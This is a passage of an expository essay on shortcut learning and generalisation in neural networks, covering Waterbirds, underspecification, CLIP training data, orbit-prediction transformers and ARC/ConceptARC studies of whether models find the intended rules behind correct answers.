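The Waterbirds test can show how much a network's performance suffers when it relies on a shortcut. According to *ExMap* (2024), the test's makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of ocean, lake or forest. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background therefore matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95 per cent.

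Of three imaginary classifiers, the first uses only the background. The second uses only the bird and is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the background. The third uses both, and is right on 99 per cent of the pictures where bird and background match and 60 per cent of those where they do not. If they match in a proportion p of the test pictures, the third scores 99p + 60(1 − p) per cent.

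| What the classifier uses | Background matches in 95% of pictures | in 50% | in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Bird and background | 97% | 80% | 62% |
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The classifier that looks only at the bird scores lowest on an in-distribution test, but scores highest by a wide margin when the correlation is reversed so that only 5 per cent of backgrounds match. Developers who chose the model with the best held-out score would therefore reject the only one that follows the intended rule.

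Real networks show the same trade-off. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) predicted that models would do poorly on groups of pictures that break the correlation. In the comparison reported in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.1 per cent on Waterbirds, but 74.9 per cent on the worst of the four groups. Group DRO, which trains the network to do better on whichever group has the highest error, gave 93.5 per cent on average and 91.4 per cent on the worst group. The ordinarily trained networks had evidently learned something about birds, since relying on the background alone would have misclassified every waterbird on land.

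The problem also appears in a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair. Networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy, but only 46.9 per cent on the group they did worst on. Blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

Group DRO works only if someone has identified the misleading feature and labelled the training pictures for it. Remedies can also fail when something other than that feature changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered which species made up the rare group in Waterbirds. One earlier remedy, PDE, had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original test, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7 per cent on the altered one. PDE had made networks rely less on the background, but it had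 not made them reliable at recognising waterbirds in general. The paper's method, which was designed for such changes, held up better.

### Identical training, different rules

In Waterbirds, using the background raises the score, so training encourages it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that networks can also learn a wrong rule that scores no better than the right one. If several rules score equally well, chance details of training decide which one a network learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back items.

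To detect this, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed that controls the random choices in training. They also took BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on about 300 million pictures, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times. To look for differences outside the training distribution, they tested all the copies on distorted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

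| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies that scored almost the same on the ordinary test differed much more on pixelated pictures, and a copy's ordinary score did little to predict its score on the distorted ones. But the largest effect in the table is the drop that all the copies share. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's score by 56 points, while the random seed changed a copy's score by only a few points in either direction. Underspecification therefore explains only a small part of the failure of these image classifiers.

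In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs from the training distribution, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

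The researchers also used a diagnostic set called HANS, which is designed to expose reliance on simple but unreliable rules. One such rule is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. That rule wrongly gives "yes" for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies scored from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs like this, where one sentence swaps the subject and object of the other.

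The lowest-scoring copies gave the wrong answer every time, as the word-overlap rule would, so they were not guessing, which would give 50 per cent. Even the best copy was only moderately better than chance, so none of the 100 had fully learned the difference between subject and object for this task, though some had come closer than others. Almost none of this was apparent from their scores on the standard test.

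We can picture training as a walk through a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and its height is the error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that used grammar and those that used word overlap lie in separate valleys. The two groups had apparently found different solutions, and more training of the same kind would probably not have moved a copy from one valley to the other. BERT is very small by today's standards, so these scores don't show how current chatbots would do on the same sentences.

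### More data, or more kinds of data

If shortcuts come from gaps in the training data, an obvious remedy is to train on far more data. The network might then learn the intended rule, or it might keep learning in the same way and do better only because the previously unfamiliar cases now fall within the training distribution. Either would raise the score on a test of those cases, so we can't tell from the score alone which happened.

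Geirhos and colleagues thought in 2020 that even datasets many times larger would contain plenty of shortcuts. Soon afterwards, the model CLIP seemed to challenge this pessimism. OpenAI had trained it to match pictures with their captions, using an enormous collection from the web. Earlier networks, trained mostly on photographs, had done badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP did much better, but it may have seen many such images in training, since the web is full of them.

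*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigated how much of CLIP's success came from having seen renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and similar pictures. Earlier work had removed pictures that closely resembled the test items, and CLIP models trained on the rest still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 11 million renditions had remained in that training set. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and used them to build a classifier that separates photographs from renditions. With it they assembled a training set of 57 million photographs, and they also removed misplaced pictures from the tests. They then trained new CLIP models on sets of equal size.

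| Training set (57 million pictures) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Including renditions in the training set more than doubled accuracy on them, with the same number of pictures and the same training method. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles therefore came from training on those styles.

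The photograph-only model still did far better than guessing, which would be right less than 1 per cent of the time with hundreds of possible labels. Some of what it learned from photographs therefore carries over to drawings, though part of its score may come from renditions that the filter missed. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Extra photographs helped, but much less than a few renditions did.

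Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures. On most of the rendition tests, the photograph-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on a random web sample, whatever the size of the training set. Adding pictures therefore did not narrow the relative gap between the model trained with drawings and the one trained without them, though the photograph-only model still gets better at drawings if both improve by the same factor. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold for larger sets too.

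In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examine how often models have seen the concepts they are tested on. Developers call a test "zero-shot" when a model gets no examples made for that test, which may suggest that the concepts in it are new to the model. The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test tasks and counted the training images in which each concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models (10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators).

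Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the count. For a concept with n training pictures,

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ n,

where a and b depend on the model and the task. If b were 10 points, going from 100 pictures of a concept to 1,000 would add 10 points, and adding another 10 would take 10,000 pictures. Each equal step in accuracy therefore costs ten times as much data as the one before.

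Models are better at recognising things that are common in their training data, but this is a correlation and could have other causes. The researchers ruled out some of these. The trend persisted when they removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test items, and when they used entirely artificial pictures and captions. They then built a test of rare concepts, called "Let It Wag!", on which current models did much worse, including some whose developers had not published their training data.

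The trend suggests that these models learn inefficiently. If they had formed a good overhypothesis about which features distinguish bird species, their accuracy should depend much less on how often they had seen each one.

Scale does help. BiT was trained on vastly more pictures than ResNet-50 and beat it on every test in the table above, by 26 to 41 points on the four sets of unusual pictures. But the comparison did not control what was in BiT's training data, so we cannot tell whether BiT learned better rules or was simply trained on more pictures of blurred and oddly placed objects. This may not matter to someone who wants to use the model, because broad training data works as well as deep understanding if it covers the cases that come up. The difference matters when we want to predict how the model will handle cases that nobody thought to include.

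### Predicting orbits and knowing the law

Planets provide a clearer test, because we know the intended rule exactly. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling objects and tides, for which an ellipse is no help.

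In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

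The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A network that had been using Newton's law should have needed few examples for this, but this network's force predictions were inaccurate. To find out what law the predictions followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses and positions, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

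They found something similar with the board game Othello, using networks trained on lists of moves from 20 million games. Roughly nine out of ten moves these networks suggested were legal. The researchers then gave them small artificial tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board position, so two games that led to the same position should get the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for this consistency, and an identical transformer that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71. Four other types of network did improve with training. When the researchers had networks reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, which was all their training required.

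Two studies from February 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment, but left the network unchanged and tried to read the force from its internal activity, using only a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After the extra training, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. Internò and colleagues also found that the extra training had weakened the network's record of speed and distance but not of mass, and that every example in that training had a sun of the same mass.

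Their result makes it hard to claim that the original network contained no information about force. But it doesn't show that the network used this information to make its predictions, because a network's activity can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The readings also had an average error of 24.5 per cent, far from an exact law. Their criticism of extra training is stronger. In a separate simulation of an exploding star, which their networks predicted badly, extra training raised the correlation for energy from about 0.2 to 0.71. Extra training can therefore make it seem that a network had already learned something it hadn't.

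Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the network failed to learn Newton's law and explain why. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. Neighbouring positions therefore started training as unrelated as distant ones. The network never learned an accurate map of space, so it lacked the distances it needed to compute the force. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the training positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors.

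The networks then predicted accurately, but the rule they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, their internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. This makes sense because two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but too few to fit an ellipse.

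The networks with the longer record also predicted orbits more accurately. As in the bird example, the model that does better on the in-distribution test has not learned the rule its designers wanted. The ellipse rule is correct for the training data, where every orbit is an ellipse, but it would fail for three stars of similar mass, whose paths are generally not ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect the networks that compute forces to do better in such unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. They knew in advance that two positions were enough and chose the limit accordingly. Their experiment shows that an ordinary network can learn the law if people who already know it arrange the training suitably.

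### People under the same shifts

People are also sensitive to context. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but removing those surroundings affects their answers much less than a network's. Someone may take a moment longer to recognise a cow on a beach, but can still easily tell that it is a cow. McCoy and colleagues note that their copies of BERT had trouble with the sentences whose subject and object were swapped, which people find simple.

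*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) attributes people's robustness to common-sense expectations about objects and other people, which come from evolution, experience or both. It adds that no mathematical theory guarantees success on out-of-distribution cases in general. People must therefore be relying on assumptions that happen to suit their world. The same assumptions can mislead them, and the paper gives stereotyping as an example of human overgeneralisation.

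A direct comparison is difficult because nobody controls what people have seen. Most adults have looked at drawings all their lives, so their skill with sketches is no more evidence of generalisation than CLIP's. A fair comparison for the model trained only on photographs would be a person who has never seen a picture. In 1962 the psychologists Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks reported that a 19-month-old boy who had grown up with almost no pictures could name familiar objects in line drawings. He was only one child, but the result suggests that people can recognise objects in drawings with little or no training on drawings.

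People take shortcuts too, especially when a test rewards them. Geirhos and colleagues compare networks to a pupil who memorises a history chapter word for word and does better in a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the subject. They also describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

The human standard for understanding orbits is lower than it first appears. Kepler predicted the planets' positions without knowing Newton's law of gravitation, yet everyone would say he understood something about orbits. Most people who know the law learned it from a teacher, and very few could work it out from a list of planetary positions.

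## Concepts inferred from a few demonstrations: the ARC experiments

The network that learned to predict orbits trained on 10 million solar systems, whereas a child learning a word, or an adult learning a card game by watching, gets only a few examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, tests how well people and machines learn from similarly few examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver usually sees two to five examples of it.

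### Learning a rule from coloured grids

An ARC puzzle shows pairs of grids of up to 30 × 30 cells, each cell in one of ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the "before" grid of each pair into the "after" grid. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to build the matching "after" grid, which counts as correct only if every cell is right.

The ARC puzzles come close to ostensive teaching, because the solver gets examples instead of a definition and shows an understanding of them by doing something, as the builder's assistant does by bringing a slab. But the solver already knows that the examples share a single rule, and therefore knows what kind of thing to look for. In this respect the puzzles are more like ostensive definition.

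Chollet also assumed that solvers can already see a grid as made up of objects, compare small quantities, and recognise simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. They should prefer a simple combination of these ideas to a complicated one when both fit the examples. The intended rule is the one a solver with this knowledge and preference would find.

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, point out that a program can solve a puzzle about counting without being able to count, because some other method may happen to work on that puzzle. They therefore designed ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle, or 480 in all. Eight of the concepts concern position or comparison:

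- above and below
- centre
- filled and not filled
- horizontal and vertical
- inside and outside
- same and different
- top and bottom on a flat grid
- top and bottom in a pile of overlapping shapes

The other eight are actions: cleaning up a pattern, completing a shape, copying, counting, extracting an object, putting things in order, extending a line to a boundary, and moving something to a boundary.

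The puzzles for a single concept vary widely. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another, the solver keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, the solver chooses what to copy based on whether the two halves of the grid are identical. A trick that works on one puzzle will probably fail on the others.

Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people, who had three tries at each grid. The participants got more than 90 per cent right on 11 of the concepts and more than 80 per cent on the other five. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, got no more than 33 per cent on any concept. The researchers had excluded another 67 people who failed the easiest puzzles or gave nonsensical explanations, so the human scores come from people who were making an effort.

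### Two rules for the middle colour

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each "before" grid is a row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person explained the rule that way. The model Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and gave a different rule. Its rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them from lowest to highest, and return the second lowest, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits all the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid.

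The invented rows below, which use the standard colour codes, show how both rules can fit.

| Row | As numbers | Middle colour | Second lowest of the rarest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: green, grey, orange | 3 5 7 | grey | grey |
| Demonstration: red, red, magenta, red, red | 2 2 6 2 2 | magenta | magenta |
| Test: blue, yellow, light blue | 1 4 8 | yellow | yellow |
| Another test: orange, green, grey | 7 3 5 | green | grey |

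The rules give different answers only in the last row, where the numbers are out of order. Someone who sees only the colours would have no reason to think of Claude's rule, because nothing about green makes it lower than orange.

### Grading the rules behind right answers

By 2025 the best models had caught up with people in accuracy. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the ConceptARC puzzles to three models that reason at length before answering. With text input and medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1 per cent of the test grids right on its first try, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 got 60.2 per cent. The people in the 2023 study, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73.0 per cent right on their first try.

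Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had found, and graded each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with every demonstration, or wrong. When the models could also write and run Python programs, about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude, and about 7 per cent for people.

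Some of the unintended rules relied on the colour numbers, as in the middle-colour puzzle. Others used a feature that happened to correlate with the right answer. For example, in a puzzle about a pile of overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which worked because the shapes on top hid part of it. A few rules were little more than a list of what to do in each demonstration.

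In over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, the grid was what the model's stated rule would produce, though the model might still have used a different rule. A bigger concern is that the rules changed from one attempt to the next. When each model tried 48 of the test grids three times, its rule got the same grade all three times on only about 55 per cent of them. A single grade is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can find the intended rule for a particular puzzle.

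The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The first is that the human data have gaps. The 2023 study collected rules only from people who had solved the puzzle, and about 19 per cent of those rules were missing or too unclear to grade. Leaving these out raises the human figure from 7.3 to 8.9 per cent. If all of them were unintended or wrong, the figure would be 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since some people probably didn't bother to write a clear explanation, but the true human figure could well be higher than 7 per cent.

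Second, people saw pictures and the models read numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also take shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, but nobody has tested this. The format does seem to matter in their own data. When o3 worked from pictures without Python, across two levels of effort, only 4 of its 59 correct answers came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, compared with about a fifth with text input. However, the puzzles o3 could solve from pictures may have been unusually easy, and another 14 of the 59 answers came with a wrong rule.

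In a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which does not change the underlying puzzles. Over two runs, the model's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. They conclude that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual digits. Grids of punctuation marks may also be harder for a language model to process, but in either case its score with digits depended partly on the choice of symbols, which the designers considered arbitrary.

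### When accuracy understates what a model found

With pictures as input, accuracy fell sharply. With Python, o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right, and without it 5.6 per cent. Yet the models often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. For models with access to Python, the table compares how often each one built the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The rule figures for text input are calculated from the researchers' breakdown of right and wrong answers.

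| Model and input | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Many of the failures with pictures were failures of vision, so the models' performance here understates their competence. They misjudged the size of the grid, put objects a cell or two out of place, or confused colours. The researchers found such errors in about half of o3's picture answers and about three quarters of Gemini's. Someone with poor eyesight might do equally badly without misunderstanding what "inside" means.

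In the table's text results, o3 built the right grid far more often than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Part of o3's lead came from unintended rules that still produced the right grid. We can't include people in this comparison because nobody recorded the rules behind their wrong answers. In the 2023 study, many of those answers were near misses by people who had clearly understood the concept.

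### Five uses of one rule

Someone who has learned a rule can usually do more with it than apply it to one new case. In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested models on five other uses of the same ARC rules:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule, which the researchers then run on several hundred grids.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule, with all five judgements correct.
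- **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing it too much.
- **Inversion:** given an "after" grid, find a "before" grid that would lead to it.

Five models each attempted the 400 training puzzles from the original ARC twice. A model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five uses. The share of puzzles passed was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share for which the model built the right grid. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 built the right grid but then failed at all five other uses.

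A model that succeeds at each of five tasks 80 per cent of the time, with unrelated failures, will succeed at all five only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the time. This drop is therefore not necessarily strong evidence that the models had not really learned the rules. For comparison, the table also gives the average score over the five uses, calculated from the published results, and the pass rate we would expect if success at one use were independent of success at another.

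| Model | Right grid | Average of the five uses | All five passed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 83.4% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 79.3% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 61.8% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 73.0% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

GPT-5.4 was only about 4 points worse at the average use than at building the grid, and Kimi was almost 10 points better. Most of the drop therefore comes from requiring five successes in a row. All the models passed more puzzles than the last column predicts, which would be expected if some puzzles are easier than others in every format.

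Beger and colleagues examined how much of the drop this arithmetic leaves unexplained. They took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed and compared two ways of asking five questions about each. At least one failure appeared 25.5 per cent of the time when they asked about the five different uses once each, and 20.2 per cent of the time when they asked about a single use five times. Testing different uses reveals slightly more failures, but most failures look like the model's ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question.

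The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, to save money. This probably lowered their scores, since Claude passed 37.6 per cent of the puzzles with a thinking budget but only 21.8 per cent without one.

To test models on unfamiliar puzzles, the researchers designed 50 new ones. The models passed between 1 and 8 per cent of them. These puzzles were harder in every format, and the share for which the models could build the right grid also fell, to between 17 and 64 per cent. We don't know how people would do on the five uses, because the researchers did not formally study this, and many people who understand a rule could not write it as a Python program. Before accepting a puzzle, the researchers showed it to colleagues, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one built the right grid.

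Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with the same model's other answers. On the original ARC puzzles, the two agreed 99.1 per cent of the time when both were correct, but only 21.1 per cent of the time when the program was correct and the other answer was wrong. The researchers take the low figure as direct evidence of something like potemkin understanding, because the models contradicted rules they had correctly written down.

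However, the low agreement is largely built into the comparison. If a correct program turns grid A into grid B, and the model wrongly judges that this pair breaks the rule, the judgement must contradict the program. If the programs had been right on every grid, they would never have agreed with a wrong answer. Agreement was above zero only because a program counted as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own grids, and some of these programs failed on others.

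The error rate after a model had written a correct program is more informative. Across all five models, it was 7 per cent for the pairs they judged, 10 per cent for the grids they worked back from and 16 per cent for the pairs they invented. So models that can write a rule as a program sometimes fail to use it. But each question came in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again. Some of the contradictions may come from inferring different rules in different conversations, and others from slips in filling in a grid by hand, which a person who had written the program could also make.

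### A hundred puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has only ten puzzles per concept, and they have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, "recolour whatever is inside the rectangle" becomes a puzzle about above and below if the program selects the objects above the rectangle instead. They used the program to build ConceptARC-100, released in November 2026. It has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, and each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids. Reviewers checked that people could work out each rule from the demonstrations.

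Qwen3.5-27B, the best model the researchers tested, got 63.5 per cent of the test grids right on the new puzzles and 86.7 per cent on the original ConceptARC, although the researchers judged the new puzzles to be no harder. They suspect that the model had seen the old ones in training. The new puzzles also look different, which may matter more for some concepts than for others. On counting, the model's score fell from 91 per cent on the old puzzles to 33 per cent on the new ones. The old puzzles usually show the count as separate bars, while the new ones show it as stripes drawn over the input grid.

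With ten test grids per puzzle, we can check whether a model has found the whole rule. Qwen solved all ten grids on 23 per cent of the puzzles, none on 7 per cent, and some but not all on the remaining 70 per cent. On most puzzles, then, it had either found a rule that covered only some of the grids or found the right rule and applied it unreliably. We can't tell which from the scores. If Qwen had either found the whole rule and applied it without error or not found it at all, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63 per cent of the puzzles and none on the rest. If its mistakes had been spread evenly over all the grids, it would have solved all ten on only about 1 per cent.

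More demonstrations can help a great deal. The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations. When they increased the number per puzzle from three to 24, the share of test grids it got right rose from 17.6 to 77.4 per cent, and the share of puzzles on which it got all ten test grids right rose from 2 to 58.3 per cent. The extra demonstrations eliminate more of the wrong rules, but they also give the network more practice at applying the right one.

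Mondorf and colleagues then examined which puzzles Qwen represents in similar ways. They recorded its internal activity after it had processed a puzzle's three demonstrations, and compared this with its activity for two other puzzles, one with the same action and one with a different action. In the middle layers, the puzzle with the same action produced the more similar activity 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When they sorted the puzzles by concept instead, the figure was 64.5 per cent. So the network groups puzzles more by what the solver has to do, such as recolouring or moving something, than by concepts such as inside and outside.

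Similar-looking grids do not seem to explain this, because the figure for actions fell by less than 2 points when the researchers compared only puzzles whose grids looked alike. This suggests that Qwen represents an action such as recolouring as something that very different puzzles have in common. But the researchers did not alter the model's activity to see whether its answers changed, so we don't know whether it relies on this representation.

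This grouping also doesn't show that the network lacks the concept of inside. A puzzle about recolouring the objects inside a box really is similar to one about recolouring the objects above a line, and people might group them together too. In the small network trained from scratch, the puzzles about enlarging objects formed their own cluster, in which those about objects inside something were separate from those about objects outside. That network distinguished inside from outside, but the action had a bigger effect on how it grouped the puzzles.

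### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are older than the best current ones, and Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download. Newer systems do much better on the harder successors to ARC. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in results the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December 2026. The best score was 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier.

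ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software. The model could evidently learn more than the lower score suggested.

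In these games, a player can try something and see what happens, while someone solving the grid puzzles sees only finished examples and cannot find out which of two fitting rules is right. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests its guesses about a game's rules with a few moves at a time and records which ones it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

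These results make it hard to maintain that AI systems cannot learn new rules from little experience. We can't tell from them how often the newest models find the intended rule, because they measure success without assessing the rules used to achieve it. The 27 per cent figure is for o3 and may be quite different for a current model.

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Beger and colleagues state that they do not consider the unintended rules incorrect. The demonstrations always fit more than one rule, so a solver can find a rule that fits all of them but is not the intended one. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few of their own puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. A solver who gives a reasonable answer other than the intended one is marked wrong without having made any error in reasoning.

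The rules behind people's wrong answers may fit the demonstrations less often than the rules behind o3's. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They started from a program for the intended rule, had a language model suggest small changes, and kept the changed programs that produced exactly the person's answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers. Of those, 1.7 per cent came from a rule that fitted all the demonstrations, and another 20.9 per cent from a rule that fitted some of them. When o3 was given ConceptARC puzzles as text and could use Python, 52 per cent of its wrong answers came with an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration.

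The puzzles were different, and the method of LeGris and colleagues would miss a rule that has little in common with the intended one. Still, it seems that people who go wrong have often settled for an overly simple rule that the examples contradict, while o3 more often found a rule that the examples supported but the designer had not thought of.

An unintended rule can still be a misunderstanding, like that of Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. A solver that treats 7 as higher than 3 has missed that the designers meant the numbers only as names for colours. But whether we should blame the solver depends on what it was told. The prompts for PotARCin, for example, contain grids of digits and ask for the common rule, without mentioning colours. Digits normally have an order, so it is not unreasonable to look for a rule that uses it.

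Claude reached the correct answer with an unintended number rule for the middle colour, so the answer is no evidence that Claude has the concept of a middle. The rule does not show that Claude lacks the concept either, since a mathematician who loves number patterns might come up with the same one. We need other puzzles on which the number rule fails, which is a good reason to have ten or even a hundred puzzles for each concept.

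Some unintended rules are worse than others. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues call this a proxy for containment. But a cell is outside a closed figure roughly when you can get from it to the edge without crossing a wall, so the rule would probably work on many other grids. Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a pile fails much more easily. If a thin, hollow frame lies on top of a solid square and hides only a little of it, the frame fills less of its own rectangle than the square does, so the rule wrongly picks the frame.

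## Defining a concept correctly and failing to use it

Exams usually contain only a few questions about each concept. If a pupil can explain what a haiku is and recognise one, the teacher will assume the pupil could also write one. Language models now take many of the same exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) ask whether the models' correct answers justify the same assumption. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

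### Why a few questions can be enough

Suppose X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, X contains possible definitions of a haiku as well as poems that may or may not be haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation as a function f that maps each text in X to 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of all interpretations a person might have, including mistaken ones.

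Human mistakes tend to follow patterns. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, and someone who thinks that the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If people make only a few kinds of mistake, a few questions can rule them all out. A keystone is a minimal set S of such questions. It has this property:

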